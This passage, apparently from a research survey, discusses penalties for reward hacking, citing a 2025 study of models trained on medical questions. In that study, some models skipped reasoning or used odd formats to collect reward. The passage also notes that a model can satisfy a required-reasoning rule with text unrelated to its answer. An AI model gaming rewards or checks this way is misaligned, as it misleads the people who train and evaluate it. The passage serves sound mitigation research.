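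Other penalties target particular shortcuts. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models to answer medical questions. Some models answered without reasoning first, or used an unusual format to collect reward. Penalising both behaviours reduced reward hacking, and accuracy remained good compared with the baselines. Such penalties can only take reward away, so they are hard to exploit for extra reward. But they cover only shortcuts the designer has anticipated, and a model can satisfy a rule that requires reasoning by writing text that has no bearing on its answer.
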